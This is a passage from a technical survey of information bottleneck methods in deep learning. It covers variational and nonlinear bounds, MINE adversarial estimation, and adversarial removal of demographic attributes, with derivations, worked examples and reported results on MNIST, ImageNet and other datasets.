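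For the label term, start from the definition, where E stands for the average over inputs, labels and draws:

I(T;Y) = E[log₂ p(y|t) − log₂ p(y)] = H(Y) + E[log₂ p(y|t)]

Now put the decoder's q(y|t) in place of p(y|t). The average of log₂ p(y|t) − log₂ q(y|t) is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative, so the replacement can only lower the result:

I(T;Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log₂ q(y|t)]

Training can ignore the constant H(Y), and what remains is the usual cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed.

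The input term contains p(t). In its place goes a reference distribution r(t), which the designer chooses in advance. The same argument now works in the other direction, because p(t) stands in the denominator:

I(X;T) = E[log₂ p(t|x)/p(t)] ≤ E[log₂ p(t|x)/r(t)] = E[D(p(t|x) ‖ r(t))]

Subtracting β times this upper bound from the lower bound on I(T;Y) gives a lower bound on the whole objective. With the sign reversed and the averages taken over N training examples, it becomes the loss that the network minimises:

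loss = (1/N) Σₙ { E_ε[−log₂ q(yₙ | μ(xₙ) + σ(xₙ)·ε)] + β · D(p(t|xₙ) ‖ r(t)) }

For r, Alemi and colleagues took independent standard normal distributions, one per neuron. The divergence then has an exact formula, which for a single neuron is

D = (μ² + σ² − 1)/(2 ln 2) − log₂ σ bits

A neuron's KL term is zero only when μ = 0 and σ = 1, where its output doesn't depend on the input. The term grows as μ moves away from zero or σ falls below 1. Once σ is small, each halving of σ adds about one bit.

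The ε in the loss comes from the reparameterisation trick, which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling had used in variational autoencoders. Sampling t directly blocks the gradient, because a number drawn from a distribution has no derivative with respect to μ or σ. The trick instead draws ε from a standard normal distribution and computes t = μ + σε. If μ is 0.5, σ is 0.2 and ε is −1.3, then t is 0.24. With the same ε, raising μ by 0.01 raises t by 0.01, and raising σ by 0.01 lowers t by 0.013. Because ε does not depend on the weights, ordinary gradient descent works, and one draw per example gives a gradient that is correct on average.

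A variational autoencoder uses the loss above with β fixed at 1, but its decoder reconstructs the input instead of predicting a label.

### Accuracy on MNIST and ImageNet

For MNIST, Alemi and colleagues used an encoder with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons, followed by 256 means and 256 standard deviations. The decoder was a single linear layer that scored the ten digits. They trained for 200 epochs in batches of 100 with the Adam optimiser, starting from a learning rate of 0.0001 that shrank by 3% every two epochs, and they tested a running average of the weights. They used no other form of regularisation. Each comparison method regularised an ordinary deterministic network:

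| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| No regularisation | 1.38% |
| Label smoothing (slightly blurred training labels) | 1.40% |
| Confidence penalty (a cost for overconfident predictions) | 1.36% |
| Dropout | 1.34% |
| Variational bottleneck, β = 0.001 | 1.13% |

The bottleneck misclassifies 25 fewer of the 10,000 test images than the baseline does. The inventors of the confidence penalty had reported an error of 1.17% with slightly different settings, and the bottleneck beats that by four images, too few to be meaningful. Alemi and colleagues also trained on all 60,000 images and compared values of β by their test error, so their best score may slightly overstate the method's performance. They claim only that the method works as a regulariser, not that it is the best one.

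At very small β, training drove σ towards zero. The network became nearly deterministic and overfitted, with clearly lower error on the training images than on the test images. At intermediate β, averaging the predictions over 12 draws of T gave better results than using a single draw. Accuracy was highest at roughly the β where this advantage disappeared.

For ImageNet, Alemi and colleagues used 1,536 activations from the second-to-last layer of a pretrained classifier, Inception ResNet V2, as the input X. They trained a new network with a stochastic layer of 1,024 neurons on these activations. It reached 80.12% accuracy at β = 0.01, compared with 78.87% at β = 0 and 78.75% for a deterministic version. The original classifier scored 80.4%, so the penalty recovered most of the accuracy that the retrained layers had lost but did not improve on the original. Alemi and colleagues attribute the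 remaining gap to too little training or poorly tuned settings.

### Resistance to altered images

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly to make the network misclassify it. Alemi and colleagues expected a noisy bottleneck to make networks more resistant to these changes, because small peculiarities of an image should not get through it. They tested it against two attacks. The fast gradient sign method takes one step, changing every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction raises the loss. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's attack searches over many steps for the smallest change that produces a wrong label.

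On the first 1,000 MNIST test images, the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced both the deterministic network and the dropout network to 0% accuracy. The variational networks stayed significantly more accurate over a fairly broad range of β. Against the one-step attack, the deterministic network kept between 1% and 5% accuracy and the dropout network between 5% and 16%, depending on the size of the change. The variational networks did better than both, by a margin that grew with β. All the models classified more than 98.4% of the unaltered images correctly, so differences in ordinary accuracy do not explain the result. When the attacker tried to turn ten zeros into ones, the attack often failed within the permitted number of steps on networks with a larger β. Where it succeeded, it had to make larger changes, concentrated in fewer pixels.

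The information penalty cannot fully explain the variational networks' robustness, because they also resisted the Carlini-Wagner attack surprisingly well when β was practically zero. Alemi and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the classifier, because a Gaussian layer followed by a linear decoder behaves approximately like a quadratic classifier, which can be more robust than a linear one. Random sampling at test time does not explain it either, since replacing T with its mean made no noticeable difference. Also, a small harmful change may still exist when an attack runs out of steps without finding one.

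On ImageNet, the attack tried to make each network label 30 correctly classified photographs as "soccer ball". It succeeded on all 30 against the deterministic network and the original classifier, but on only 17 against the variational network. The other 13 attacks still made the variational network give some other wrong label. The average size of the change to a photograph was 43.3 for the variational network, 14.4 for the original classifier and 6.5 for the deterministic one.

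### How far the penalty lies above the information

The penalty exceeds I(X;T) by exactly the divergence between p(t) and r(t), as noted when the bound first came up. The reason is that log₂ p(t|x)/r(t) splits into log₂ p(t|x)/p(t), which averages to the information, and log₂ p(t)/r(t), which averages to the divergence:

penalty = I(X;T) + D(p(t) ‖ r(t))

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck*, state the same identity and point out that the bound is exact only if r equals p(t), the distribution of T averaged over all inputs.

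Suppose a neuron encodes one of two equally likely inputs at +2 and the other at −2, each with noise of standard deviation 1. With a standard normal reference, the formula for one neuron gives 4/(2 ln 2) = 2.89 bits for either input, but no representation can carry more than 1 bit about a choice between two inputs. The true value is 0.91 bits, the figure given earlier for two activations 4σ apart. The other 1.97 bits are the divergence between the two-peaked distribution of T and the single-peaked reference.

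A better reference reduces the error but does not remove it. T has mean 0 and variance 5, of which 4 comes from the positions of the two clouds and 1 from the noise. The best-fitting normal distribution has the same mean and variance, and gives a penalty of ½ log₂ 5 = 1.16 bits. This is still more than 1 bit because a normal distribution has only one peak, while the distribution of T has two.

The penalty can therefore fall without any loss of information. Dividing the neuron's output by √5 puts the clouds at +0.89 and −0.89 with noise of 0.45. They overlap exactly as before and T still carries 0.91 bits, but the penalty with the standard normal reference drops from 2.89 to 1.16 bits. Training makes use of such changes, so the penalty both removes information and pulls the overall distribution of T towards r. The penalty can also be high when T carries no information about the input. If the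 neuron encoded both inputs at +3 with unit noise, the penalty would be 6.5 bits.

Alemi and colleagues report that their best MNIST networks stored roughly 10 to 100 bits about each image, and that their ImageNet network needed only about 45 bits, against more than 10,000 at β = 0. These figures are values of the penalty, which is an upper bound on I(X;T). If X is drawn uniformly from the training images, I(X;T) cannot exceed 15.9 bits for MNIST's 60,000 images or about 20 bits for ImageNet's roughly one million, so nearly all of the 10,000 bits are error in the bound. Over all possible photographs, the true information could be larger than 20 bits, but the penalty would still give only an upper limit. The drop from 10,000 to 45 shows that the network's outputs moved much closer to the reference and that I(X;T) is at most about 45 bits with the penalty, but not that the penalty removed 9,955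 bits of information.

### When T carries nothing

If β is too large, the loss is lowest when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1. The penalty is then zero, but T is pure noise and the decoder gets no information about the input. Researchers working on variational autoencoders call this posterior collapse, and it can also happen to individual neurons. According to *λ-VAE* (2026), a neuron whose overall distribution matches the standard normal reference carries −log₂ σ bits about the input, which is 1 bit at σ = 0.5, 0.15 bits at σ = 0.9 and 0 bits at σ = 1.

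To visualise the process, Alemi and colleagues trained a network with only two neurons in the random layer and plotted each test image as an ellipse covering 95% of its noise. As β rose, the ellipses grew relative to the distances between them. At β = 0.1, the ellipses for images of the same digit largely overlapped, but different digits were still distinguishable, so the predictions remained good. Beyond a critical value of β, the ellipses for different digits overlapped too, and essentially all the label information was lost.

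In the network with 256 neurons, the error rose sharply much earlier, at β of about 0.01. Alemi and colleagues explain that I(X;T) had fallen below log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, which is too little to tell ten digits apart. However, the loss does not require I(X;T) to be this low at β = 0.01. Suppose an encoder recognises the digits and gives each one its own neuron, with a mean of 5 for that digit, a mean of 0 for the others and noise of standard deviation 1. Its penalty is 18 bits, which adds 0.18 bits to the loss, and a linear decoder misreads the digit in fewer than 0.2% of draws. The total loss is about 0.19 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for a constant T.

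A network that collapses at β = 0.01 has therefore probably got stuck, perhaps because of its starting point. Alemi and colleagues set the initial σ of each neuron to about 0.007, which makes the penalty for 256 neurons roughly 1,700 bits. At β = 0.01, this adds 17 bits to the loss, five times the loss from guessing the digit. The first training steps would then mostly raise the noise, before the decoder had learned to use the signal. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Wolpert (2019), in *Nonlinear Information Bottleneck*, warn of a related failure, in which too much initial noise swamps the gradient from the prediction term and the network settles on a T that carries no information.

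### What the decoder misses

The lower bound on I(T;Y) depends on how well the decoder predicts Y from T. For example, suppose a neuron with unit noise places four equally likely inputs at −6, −2, 2 and 6, where the outer two have one label and the inner two have the other. T then carries about 0.9 bits about the label. A linear decoder of the kind used for MNIST computes a probability that only rises or only falls as T increases, so its best prediction is 50% everywhere, and the bound is 0 bits.

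This weakness can be useful during training. The variational loss does not reward the encoder for label information that the decoder cannot use, so the encoder has to rearrange the inputs until a linear rule separates them. Exact mutual information does not reward such a rearrangement, and the variational loss therefore avoids one of Amjad and Geiger's objections to it.

The training loss also differs slightly from the cross-entropy that matters when the network makes predictions, as Kirsch and colleagues point out. Training takes the logarithm of the decoder's probability for each draw of T and then averages. A network that averages its predictions over several draws averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm, which always gives an equal or smaller loss. Training with one draw per example therefore minimises an upper bound on the loss of the averaged prediction. Kirsch and colleagues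 also prove that a training loss of c bits limits the share of wrong answers on the training set to 1 − 2^(−c), which is 6.7% for a loss of 0.1 bits.

The original bottleneck and the deep version also make different independence assumptions. In the 1999 method, T may depend on the label only through the input, which Wieczorek and Roth (2020), in *On the Difference Between the Information Bottleneck and the Deep Information Bottleneck*, write as T–X–Y. In the deep version, the network produces its label from T alone, so the input can influence that label only through T, or X–T–Y. Requiring both excludes many joint distributions. For example, if both hold for the true labels, T must contain all the information the input contains about them.

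Wieczorek and Roth show that the deep version does not need the first assumption. Without it,

I(T;Y) = H(Y) + E[log₂ p(y|t)] + I(Y;T|X) + L(Y;T|X)

where the average treats T and Y as independent once X is known, as the network does when it samples them. The term I(Y;T|X) is the information that T and Y share beyond what X explains, and L is the same divergence with its two distributions exchanged. Neither can be negative, so leaving them out still gives a lower bound, and both are zero when T–X–Y holds. What the bottleneck really requires, they argue, is that no direct influence runs from Y to T, since otherwise the network could simply copy the label into T. An encoder that receives only the input meets this condition. Kirsch and colleagues avoid the conflict in another way, by treating the true label and the predicted label as two variables. T–X–Y then applies to the true label, and the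 predicted label depends only on T.

### A bound without a reference

The simplest way to tighten the upper bound is to train the reference distribution along with the network. Kolchinsky and colleagues do this variationally with Student's t-distributions, whose scale and shape adapt during training. In the two-input example, fitting the reference reduced the penalty from 2.89 to 1.16 bits.

Their own method, the nonlinear information bottleneck, removes the reference. With equal noise σ on every neuron, T is a mixture of N equal Gaussian clouds, one around the clean activation vector f(xᵢ) of each example. An upper bound on the information then follows from the distances between the centres:

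I(X;T) ≤ −(1/N) Σᵢ log₂ [ (1/N) Σⱼ exp(−‖f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)‖² / 2σ²) ]

For the inputs at +2 and −2, the squared distance is 16 and the bound is 1.00 bits. The bound cannot exceed log₂ N, and it becomes exact when the centres form tight, well-separated clusters. Unlike the penalty with a fixed reference, this one does not change when all the clouds shift by the same amount.

Computing the distances takes about n² comparisons for a batch of n examples, instead of n, and the batches must not be too small when T has many neurons. If the noise starts out too small, all the clouds lie many standard deviations apart, the bound is almost exactly log₂ N, and its gradient is too close to zero to make the network compress. Kolchinsky and colleagues found that an initial σ of 1, adjusted during training, worked across their tasks, and that the method also worked with initial values several orders of magnitude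 apart.

They compared the two bottlenecks on MNIST, FashionMNIST and a dataset of Californian house prices. Both networks had a random layer of five neurons, with noise that did not vary with the input. Both also used the square of the penalty, because the ordinary objective breaks down when the input fixes the label, a problem that a later section takes up. The comparison did not rely on either bound for the information about the input. Instead, the group computed I(X;T) by sampling. These are the bits of label information on test data when I(X;T) is 3.3 bits:

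| Dataset | Nonlinear bottleneck | Variational bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.99 | 2.88 |
| FashionMNIST | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| House prices | 1.13 | 1.07 |

The gains are consistent but small, about a tenth of a bit or less, while the representations differ more visibly. The nonlinear bottleneck grouped the images of each class into tighter clusters than the variational version did. On the house prices, it arranged the activations of the five neurons almost along a line, with one direction accounting for 99.8% of the variance, compared with 69% for the variational version. A line suits this task because a price is one number. Kolchinsky and colleagues did not test resistance to attacks, and they tried only a very narrow layer, where a bound based on distances works best.

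### The tighter bound of 2024

Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues (2024), in *Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning*, changed the other half of the loss. Where Alemi and colleagues drop the constant H(Y), they subtract the entropy of the decoder's own predictions, capped at H(Y):

loss = cross-entropy + β · penalty − min{H(Y), entropy of the predictions}

The name overstates the change. The new loss is closer to the exact objective than a loss that omits H(Y), but restoring this constant to that loss gives a bound at least as tight as the new one, because the subtracted minimum is never larger than H(Y). The bound on I(X;T) and its error are unchanged. The extra term rewards less confident predictions, and Weingarten and colleagues compare it with the confidence penalty.

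It did help accuracy. They retrained the last layers of an ImageNet classifier and of BERT, a language model that they used to sort film reviews into positive and negative, five times for each setting. The attack on the photographs was the one-step method with the smaller of two step sizes, and the attack on the reviews replaced words with synonyms:

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Successful attacks | Review accuracy | Successful attacks |
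|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.2% | 68.9% | 93.0% | 100% |
| Variational bottleneck, β = 0.001 | 73.7% | 59.5% | 91.0% | 41.6% |
| Added entropy term, β = 0.001 | 75.5% | 62.8% | 93.2% | 28.4% |
| Variational bottleneck, β = 0.1 | 72.1% | 58.4% | 89.4% | 99.1% |
| Added entropy term, β = 0.1 | 74.8% | 57.9% | 89.2% | 100% |

At β = 0.001 the entropy term recovered about half of the accuracy lost to the bottleneck on ImageNet, but the attacks succeeded somewhat more often. On the reviews it improved both accuracy and resistance to attack. A stronger penalty does not always bring more resistance (last two rows). At β = 0.1 the synonym attack succeeded almost every time, and an attack that misspells words succeeded more often against both bottleneck networks (90% and 99%) than against the original (54%).

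Weingarten and colleagues also plotted an information plane for the review classifier and saw repeated cycles of fitting and compression. They calculated I(X;T) as the entropy of the reference minus the entropy of the noise. The entropy of the reference never changes, so this curve reflects only how the network adjusted σ during training and cannot show whether the information about the input rose or fell.

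### Simpler penalties

Kirsch and colleagues asked how much of this machinery a network needs. They begin by rewriting the objective. The information about the input splits into a part that concerns the label and a part that does not, I(X;T) = I(T;Y) + I(X;T|Y), and minimising the original objective is equivalent to minimising

H(Y|T) + β′ · I(X;T|Y)

with a rescaled weight β′. The cross-entropy loss already bounds the first term. For the second, the zero-entropy noise described in the previous section guarantees that

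I(X;T|Y) ≤ h(T|Y) ≤ h(T)

The variance of each neuron in turn limits these entropies, which leads to three penalties: the logarithm of each neuron's variance within a class, the logarithm of its variance over all inputs, and the squared-activation penalty from the previous section. None of them needs a reference or a second set of outputs for σ.

These penalties are closely related to the variational bound. If the noise is fixed, the variational penalty with a standard normal reference equals E‖T‖²/(2 ln 2) plus a constant, so penalising squared activations gives the same gradient. Penalising the logarithm of the overall variance corresponds to choosing the best-fitting normal reference for each neuron, and gives the same 1.16 bits in the two-input example. Penalising the variance within a class targets only the information beyond the label. If the two inputs in the example have different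 labels, that information is zero, and so is the bound once the entropy of the noise is subtracted.

*Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) analyses this last bound. It is exact when the representation of each class is Gaussian, and reducing any single neuron's variance within a class strictly lowers it. Training that draws the representations of a class together therefore lowers this upper bound on I(X;T|Y).

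Zhang and colleagues developed a similar method using variational bounds. A penalty on the total I(X;T) does not control what the information is about. For example, 3.3 bits could identify the digit or describe the slant of the handwriting, and only the prediction loss favours the first. Zhang and colleagues keep the usual penalty and add a second one with a separate reference r(t|y) for each class or group of classes. The second penalty equals I(X;T|Y) plus the mismatch between each class and its own reference. They place the centres of the references at equal distances from one another, which also pushes the classes apart. Their theorem states what the two penalties jointly bound, but it does not guarantee better accuracy. In their experiments, classification improved most clearly when training data were scarce.

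On CIFAR-10, Kirsch and colleagues trained residual networks with a 256-neuron noisy layer and tracked them on the information plane using a nearest-neighbour estimator. With all three penalties, the networks traded information about the input against information about the label as bottleneck theory predicts. The squared-activation penalty gave the same result on Imagenette, a set of full-size photographs from ten ImageNet classes. They also ran four attacks on CIFAR-10 networks and counted an image as safe only if the network withstood all of them. Networks with the squared-activation penalty were more robust than one trained on cross-entropy alone, with similar accuracy on unattacked images. Robustness was greatest at intermediate values of I(X;T).

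Kirsch and colleagues ran the same test with ordinary weight decay and the same added noise. Those networks followed similar paths on the information plane but were less robust than the network without any penalty. Two networks can therefore have nearly the same estimated information about the input and the label but respond very differently to an attack, so the amount of information in T alone cannot explain the robustness that bottleneck training produces.

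## Adversarial bounds: a second network that estimates the information

The variational penalty requires a formula for the noisy distribution p(t|x), and it can be far above the true information when the reference distribution fits T badly. An adversarial bound needs neither the formula nor the reference distribution, because a second network learns to estimate the information from samples while the main network trains to lower that estimate. But the estimate lies below the true value, so a low estimate may only mean that the second network failed to detect the information.

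### Telling real pairs from shuffled ones

Mutual information is the divergence between the joint distribution of X and T and the distribution they would have if they were independent. Both are easy to sample. Running a batch of inputs through a noisy encoder gives pairs (x, t) from the joint distribution, and shuffling the activations among the inputs gives pairs from the independent one. If T carries no information about X, the two distributions are the same.

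Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, built an estimator on this comparison, known as MINE. It uses a formula by the mathematicians Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan. In bits, the formula is

I(X;T) = max over s of { E_real[s(x,t)] − log₂ E_shuffled[2^s(x,t)] }

where s is any function that gives each pair a number, its score. High scores for real pairs raise the first term. The second term subtracts more if shuffled pairs also score highly.

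Suppose a neuron outputs 0 for the two cats and 1 for the two dogs in the four photographs from the opening section. The output matches the photograph in every real pair, but in only half of the shuffled pairs. Let s be 1 for matching pairs and a very large negative number for the others. The first term is 1, the average of 2^s over shuffled pairs is ½ · 2 + ½ · 0 = 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the formula gives 1 bit, the true value. If s is instead −1 for the pairs that don't match, the average of 2^s is 1.25 and the result is 1 − 0.32 = 0.68 bits.

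Belghazi and colleagues prove that no choice of scores can make the formula exceed the true value. They multiply each pair's probability in the shuffled distribution by 2^s, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. The formula falls short of the true value by the divergence of the real distribution from this reweighted one, which is never negative. In the example with scores of 1 and −1, the reweighted distribution gives each fitting pair a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.25, and the divergence is the missing 0.32 bits. The shortfall is zero when s equals the logarithm of the ratio between the real and shuffled probabilities, plus any constant.

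### Training the estimator

In MINE, a neural network computes the score. Belghazi and colleagues call it the statistics network, and it trains as follows:

1. Draw a batch of inputs and compute their activations, which gives the real pairs.
2. Draw other activations and match them with the same inputs, which gives the shuffled pairs.
3. Compute the average score of the real pairs minus the logarithm of the average of 2^s over the shuffled pairs.
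4. Adjust the weights of the statistics network to raise this value, and repeat.

Belghazi and colleagues prove that the estimate can come as close as desired to the true value, given enough samples and a suitable network. They tested it on correlated Gaussian vectors, for which the exact information is known. When each vector was a single number, both MINE and the nearest-neighbour method of Kraskov and colleagues were almost exactly right. When each had 20 numbers, MINE was much closer to the true value.

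Small batches bias the gradient used in training. The gradient of the second term is a ratio, E[2^s ∇s] / E[2^s], where ∇s is the gradient of the score, and each batch gives only a noisy estimate of the denominator. For example, if the numerator is always 1, and the denominator is 1 in half of the batches and 3 in the other half, the ratio averages 0.67. The correct ratio is 1 divided by the average denominator of 2, or 0.5. Belghazi and colleagues reduce this bias by replacing the batch's denominator with a moving average over many batches. They also tested a related formula without the logarithm, which has an unbiased gradient but gives a lower value for the same scores.

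Training can still fail. Choi and Lee (2022) tested MINE on a simple problem in *Combating the Instability of Mutual Information-based Losses via Regularization*, estimating the information that a uniformly drawn category carries about itself. With batches of 100, the estimate settled, but its two terms kept drifting up or down together, because adding a constant to every score changes both terms equally. With batches of 32, the estimate diverged. Choi and Lee attribute the divergence to pairs that occur only after shuffling. These appear only in the second term, so training pushes their scores down indefinitely.

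Their remedy is a penalty on the squared distance between the second term and a fixed number. The penalty does not change the best achievable bound, since adding a constant to all scores can bring the second term to any value. It stopped both the drift and the divergence in their tests. The batch must still grow exponentially with the true information to keep the variance of the estimate under control, as the next section explains.

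### The contest between encoder and estimator

To use MINE as a penalty, Belghazi and colleagues put the estimate in place of I(X;T) in the bottleneck objective:

min over encoder and decoder, max over s: prediction loss + β · { E_real[s(x,t)] − log₂ E_shuffled[2^s(x,t)] }

Training alternates between steps that update the statistics network to raise the estimate and a step that updates the encoder and decoder to lower the whole objective. The encoder's gradient passes through the statistics network, so the encoder learns to produce activations for which real pairs score no higher than shuffled ones. It can do this by making the activations of different inputs overlap, which is the compression that the bottleneck objective rewards. The procedure resembles training a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones.

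The main argument for this method is that it works with any kind of noise. The variational penalty requires a usable formula for p(t|x), and there usually isn't one if the noise enters at the input and then passes through several nonlinear layers. MINE needs only samples of T, which we get by running the network.

MINE also avoids the error from a reference distribution. In the previous section's two-input example, where the variational penalty was 2.89 bits, MINE can approach the true 0.91 bits from below. Shifting or rescaling T does not change the formula's maximum value, so the encoder gains nothing by moving its activations towards a preferred shape.

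The encoder still needs some noise. In a deterministic network, the exact information is infinite or constant, so a better estimator only gets closer to a useless value.

### The MNIST comparison

Belghazi and colleagues tested the penalty in the set-up that Alemi and colleagues had used for MNIST. They tried three encoders: one with the same Gaussian layer, one that adds Gaussian noise to the image, and one that receives random numbers as an extra input alongside the image. The statistics network had two layers of 512 neurons, with noise added at each layer. Because noise in the image might help by itself, they also added it to the variational bottleneck. The errors are averages over ten runs:

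| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Variational bottleneck | 1.13% |
| Variational bottleneck, noise added to the image | 1.06% |
| MINE, Gaussian layer | 1.11% |
| MINE, random numbers as extra input | 1.10% |
| MINE, noise added to the image | 1.01% |

The best MINE network misclassifies 12 fewer of the 10,000 test images than the variational bottleneck does. Adding the same noise to the variational bottleneck lowers its error from 1.13% to 1.06%, which accounts for seven of those images and leaves a gap of five. When the encoder has the same Gaussian layer in both methods, switching from the variational penalty to MINE changes the result by two images. Belghazi and colleagues describe MINE as superior in these settings, but they do not report the spread between runs, and differences this small could be chance. The experiment shows that the contest between the two networks can train a classifier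 at least as accurate as the variational one, using noise that has no density formula.

### Lowering a lower bound

Accuracy does not reveal whether the penalty removed information. Each of the two methods has an error, but the errors have opposite signs:

variational penalty = I(X;T) + mismatch between T and the reference

adversarial estimate = I(X;T) − shortfall of the statistics network

A low variational penalty therefore guarantees low information, but a low adversarial estimate does not, because the encoder can lower the estimate either by losing information or by making the second network underestimate it more.

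Suppose two neurons are each positive or negative, independently and equally often, and the sign of the first gives a person's gender. An adversary that can use only a linear rule finds the full 1 bit. If the encoder then multiplies the first neuron's sign by the second's, gender depends on whether the two signs agree. The linear rule with the lowest cross-entropy now assigns 50% to each gender, so the estimate drops from 1 bit to 0. T still contains the full bit, because multiplying the two signs again recovers the original sign.

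This could not happen if the statistics network reached its best possible scores after every change to the encoder, because the shortfall would always be zero. In practice the network has limited size and takes only a few training steps between encoder updates.

The clearest tests come from a narrower use of adversarial training that aims to hide one attribute A of the input, such as gender. The adversary is then a classifier that predicts A from T, and H(A) minus its cross-entropy loss is a lower bound on I(A;T). *PASS* (2025), a paper on protecting private attributes, proves that this bound falls short of I(A;T) by the average divergence between the true probabilities of A given T and the classifier's predictions. The amount of information about A that remains in T is therefore unknown, and an attacker with a better classifier can exploit that information. A researcher can check for this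 by freezing the encoder after training and fitting a new classifier to its representations to act as the attacker.

### Attributes that a new classifier recovers

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, ran this check on Twitter messages. They trained networks to predict either the sentiment of a message, taken from its emojis, or whether it mentioned another user. Meanwhile, an adversary with one hidden layer learned to predict the writer's race, gender or age group from the representation. The race labels were a proxy derived from the writer's location and wording. The data contained equal numbers from both groups, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

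The encoder is trained against the adversary through gradient reversal. A layer between the two networks passes the activations on unchanged but multiplies the gradient by a negative number on the way back, so the encoder's weights move opposite to the direction that would help the adversary.

In each case the adversary's accuracy dropped to around 50% during training. The attacker had the same architecture and trained on the same messages, yet it did better:

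| Task | Hidden attribute | Attacker's accuracy without an adversary in training | Attacker's accuracy with an adversary in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training made race harder to recover but barely affected gender and age. The remaining information may be small when measured in bits. An accuracy of 63.1% on an evenly split attribute means that T holds at least 0.05 bits about it, and an accuracy of 71.5% means at least 0.14 bits, though a better attacker might find more.

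Elazar and Goldberg ruled out overfitting as the explanation. If the encoder had learned to hide the attribute only in the training messages, an attacker would fail on those messages. They trained attackers on 90% of the training messages and tested them on the other 10%, and the attackers' accuracy was between 58.1% and 64.3%.

They then strengthened the adversary, but no setting removed the attributes completely. Widening its hidden layer from 300 to as many as 8,000 neurons helped in some cases, but not for race in the sentiment task. Giving the adversary more weight also helped in some cases, but at five times the default weight the sentiment classifier no longer learned its task. Using five adversaries with different starting weights lowered the attacker's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8% for race in the sentiment task, and with ten the model could not learn the main task at all.

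### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (Paul, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) reports the same gap in a network trained to predict the age of mice from gene activity while hiding their sex, the tissue, the sequencing platform and the source dataset. The adversary received five updates for every two adversarial updates of the encoder, to make it a strong opponent. Its predictions became less and less related to the true attributes, but a logistic regression fitted afterwards still recovered a considerable amount of information about them. The regression's accuracy mostly fell as the adversarial weight rose.

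Paul and colleagues suggest that the adversary may have been too small and that some attributes may be correlated with age, in which case the network cannot discard them without predicting age less well. Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the adversary had hidden layers of 256 and 128 neurons, while logistic regression is linear. A more likely cause is that the adversary trained on a representation that kept changing, while the logistic regression trained on a fixed one. Elazar and Goldberg's attacker also trained on a fixed representation, and it too beat an adversary, one of its own size.

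Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough recent test in *TEMPER*, using the vectors that face recognition systems store for each person. These vectors also reveal gender and ethnicity. The team trained a transformation of the vectors against a gender classifier, at four penalty weights between 10 and 10,000. The classifier's accuracy was at most 51.8%, but a separate network trained on the transformed vectors reached at least 62.2%.

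In this variant, the classifier received a noisy sample of each vector, while the attacker received the vector without noise. Part of the gap may come from the noise rather than from a weak classifier. The practical lesson is the same, because the system stores the vector without noise.

An attacker can also fail for reasons unrelated to how much information the vectors contain. In one of these models, the vectors had clustered around a common direction, and an attacker trained without rescaling its inputs or correcting for unequal group sizes assigned every face to the larger gender group. Öztürk and colleagues therefore judge each method by the most successful of four types of attacker. They also tested an older technique that erases the directions a linear classifier could use. It reduced a linear attacker's accuracy on gender from 65.1% to 48.0%, but a nonlinear attacker's accuracy was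 95.8% before the erasure and 96.0% after. If the two genders are equally common, 96.0% accuracy implies that at least 0.76 of the 1 bit of gender information remains.

Their own method has two safeguards against an encoder that hides information instead of removing it. It rescales the classifier's inputs, so squeezing the vectors together does not make the classifier less certain. It also trains the classifier on vectors from earlier steps, so the encoder gains less by moving the attribute into directions the classifier has stopped using. The strongest attacker's accuracy on gender fell to 52.5% or less in a version that still recognised 82.4% of genuine matches, compared with 76.7% for the best earlier method. Attackers trained on data closer to the test faces changed such results by at most 3.5%.

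Öztürk and colleagues note that an attacker above chance proves that the attribute is present, but an attacker at chance does not prove that it is absent. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025) also acknowledges that no test can guarantee privacy against every possible attacker, and uses a test classifier with about twice the capacity of the training adversary. Such tests are a sensible minimum, although the results of Elazar and Goldberg and of Paul and colleagues suggest that the classifier's size matters less than training it from scratch on a fixed representation.

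### An upper bound that needs a perfect adversary

An adversary can also supply an upper bound, under a strong condition. Song, Kalluri and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Controllable Fair Representations*, wanted representations of people that are useful for many tasks but reveal little about a sensitive attribute A. They maximise the information about everything else and keep I(A;T) below a limit that the user sets. If q(a|t) is the adversary's prediction and r(a) is an estimate of how common each value of the attribute is, then

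I(A;T) ≤ E[log₂ q(a|t)/r(a)] + ℓ

where ℓ is a limit on the divergence between the true probabilities p(a|t) and the adversary's predictions. An adversary at its optimum has ℓ = 0, and then the first term alone is an upper bound.

If r matches the true frequencies, the first term equals the lower bound from ordinary adversarial training, and ℓ has to cover the whole gap between that bound and the true information. In the example with the two signs, the linear adversary gives a first term of 0 bits, and ℓ is 1 bit. Nobody can compute ℓ in a real network, because it depends on p(a|t), the distribution the adversary approximates, so the method drops ℓ during training.

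Song and colleagues therefore also use the variational penalty, which is a guaranteed upper bound on all the information T carries, including its information about the attribute. They recommend the variational bound to users who value guarantees, and the adversarial bound to users who want T to keep more information. The variational bound is often too loose to be useful. In one experiment on census data they set its limit to 10, while gender, recorded as one of two values, has an entropy of at most 1 bit.

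Their procedure automatically raises a bound's penalty weight whenever the bound exceeds its limit, so the user chooses an amount of information instead of searching for a suitable β. One such run kept more information about the other features than the best of 25 runs with fixed weights.

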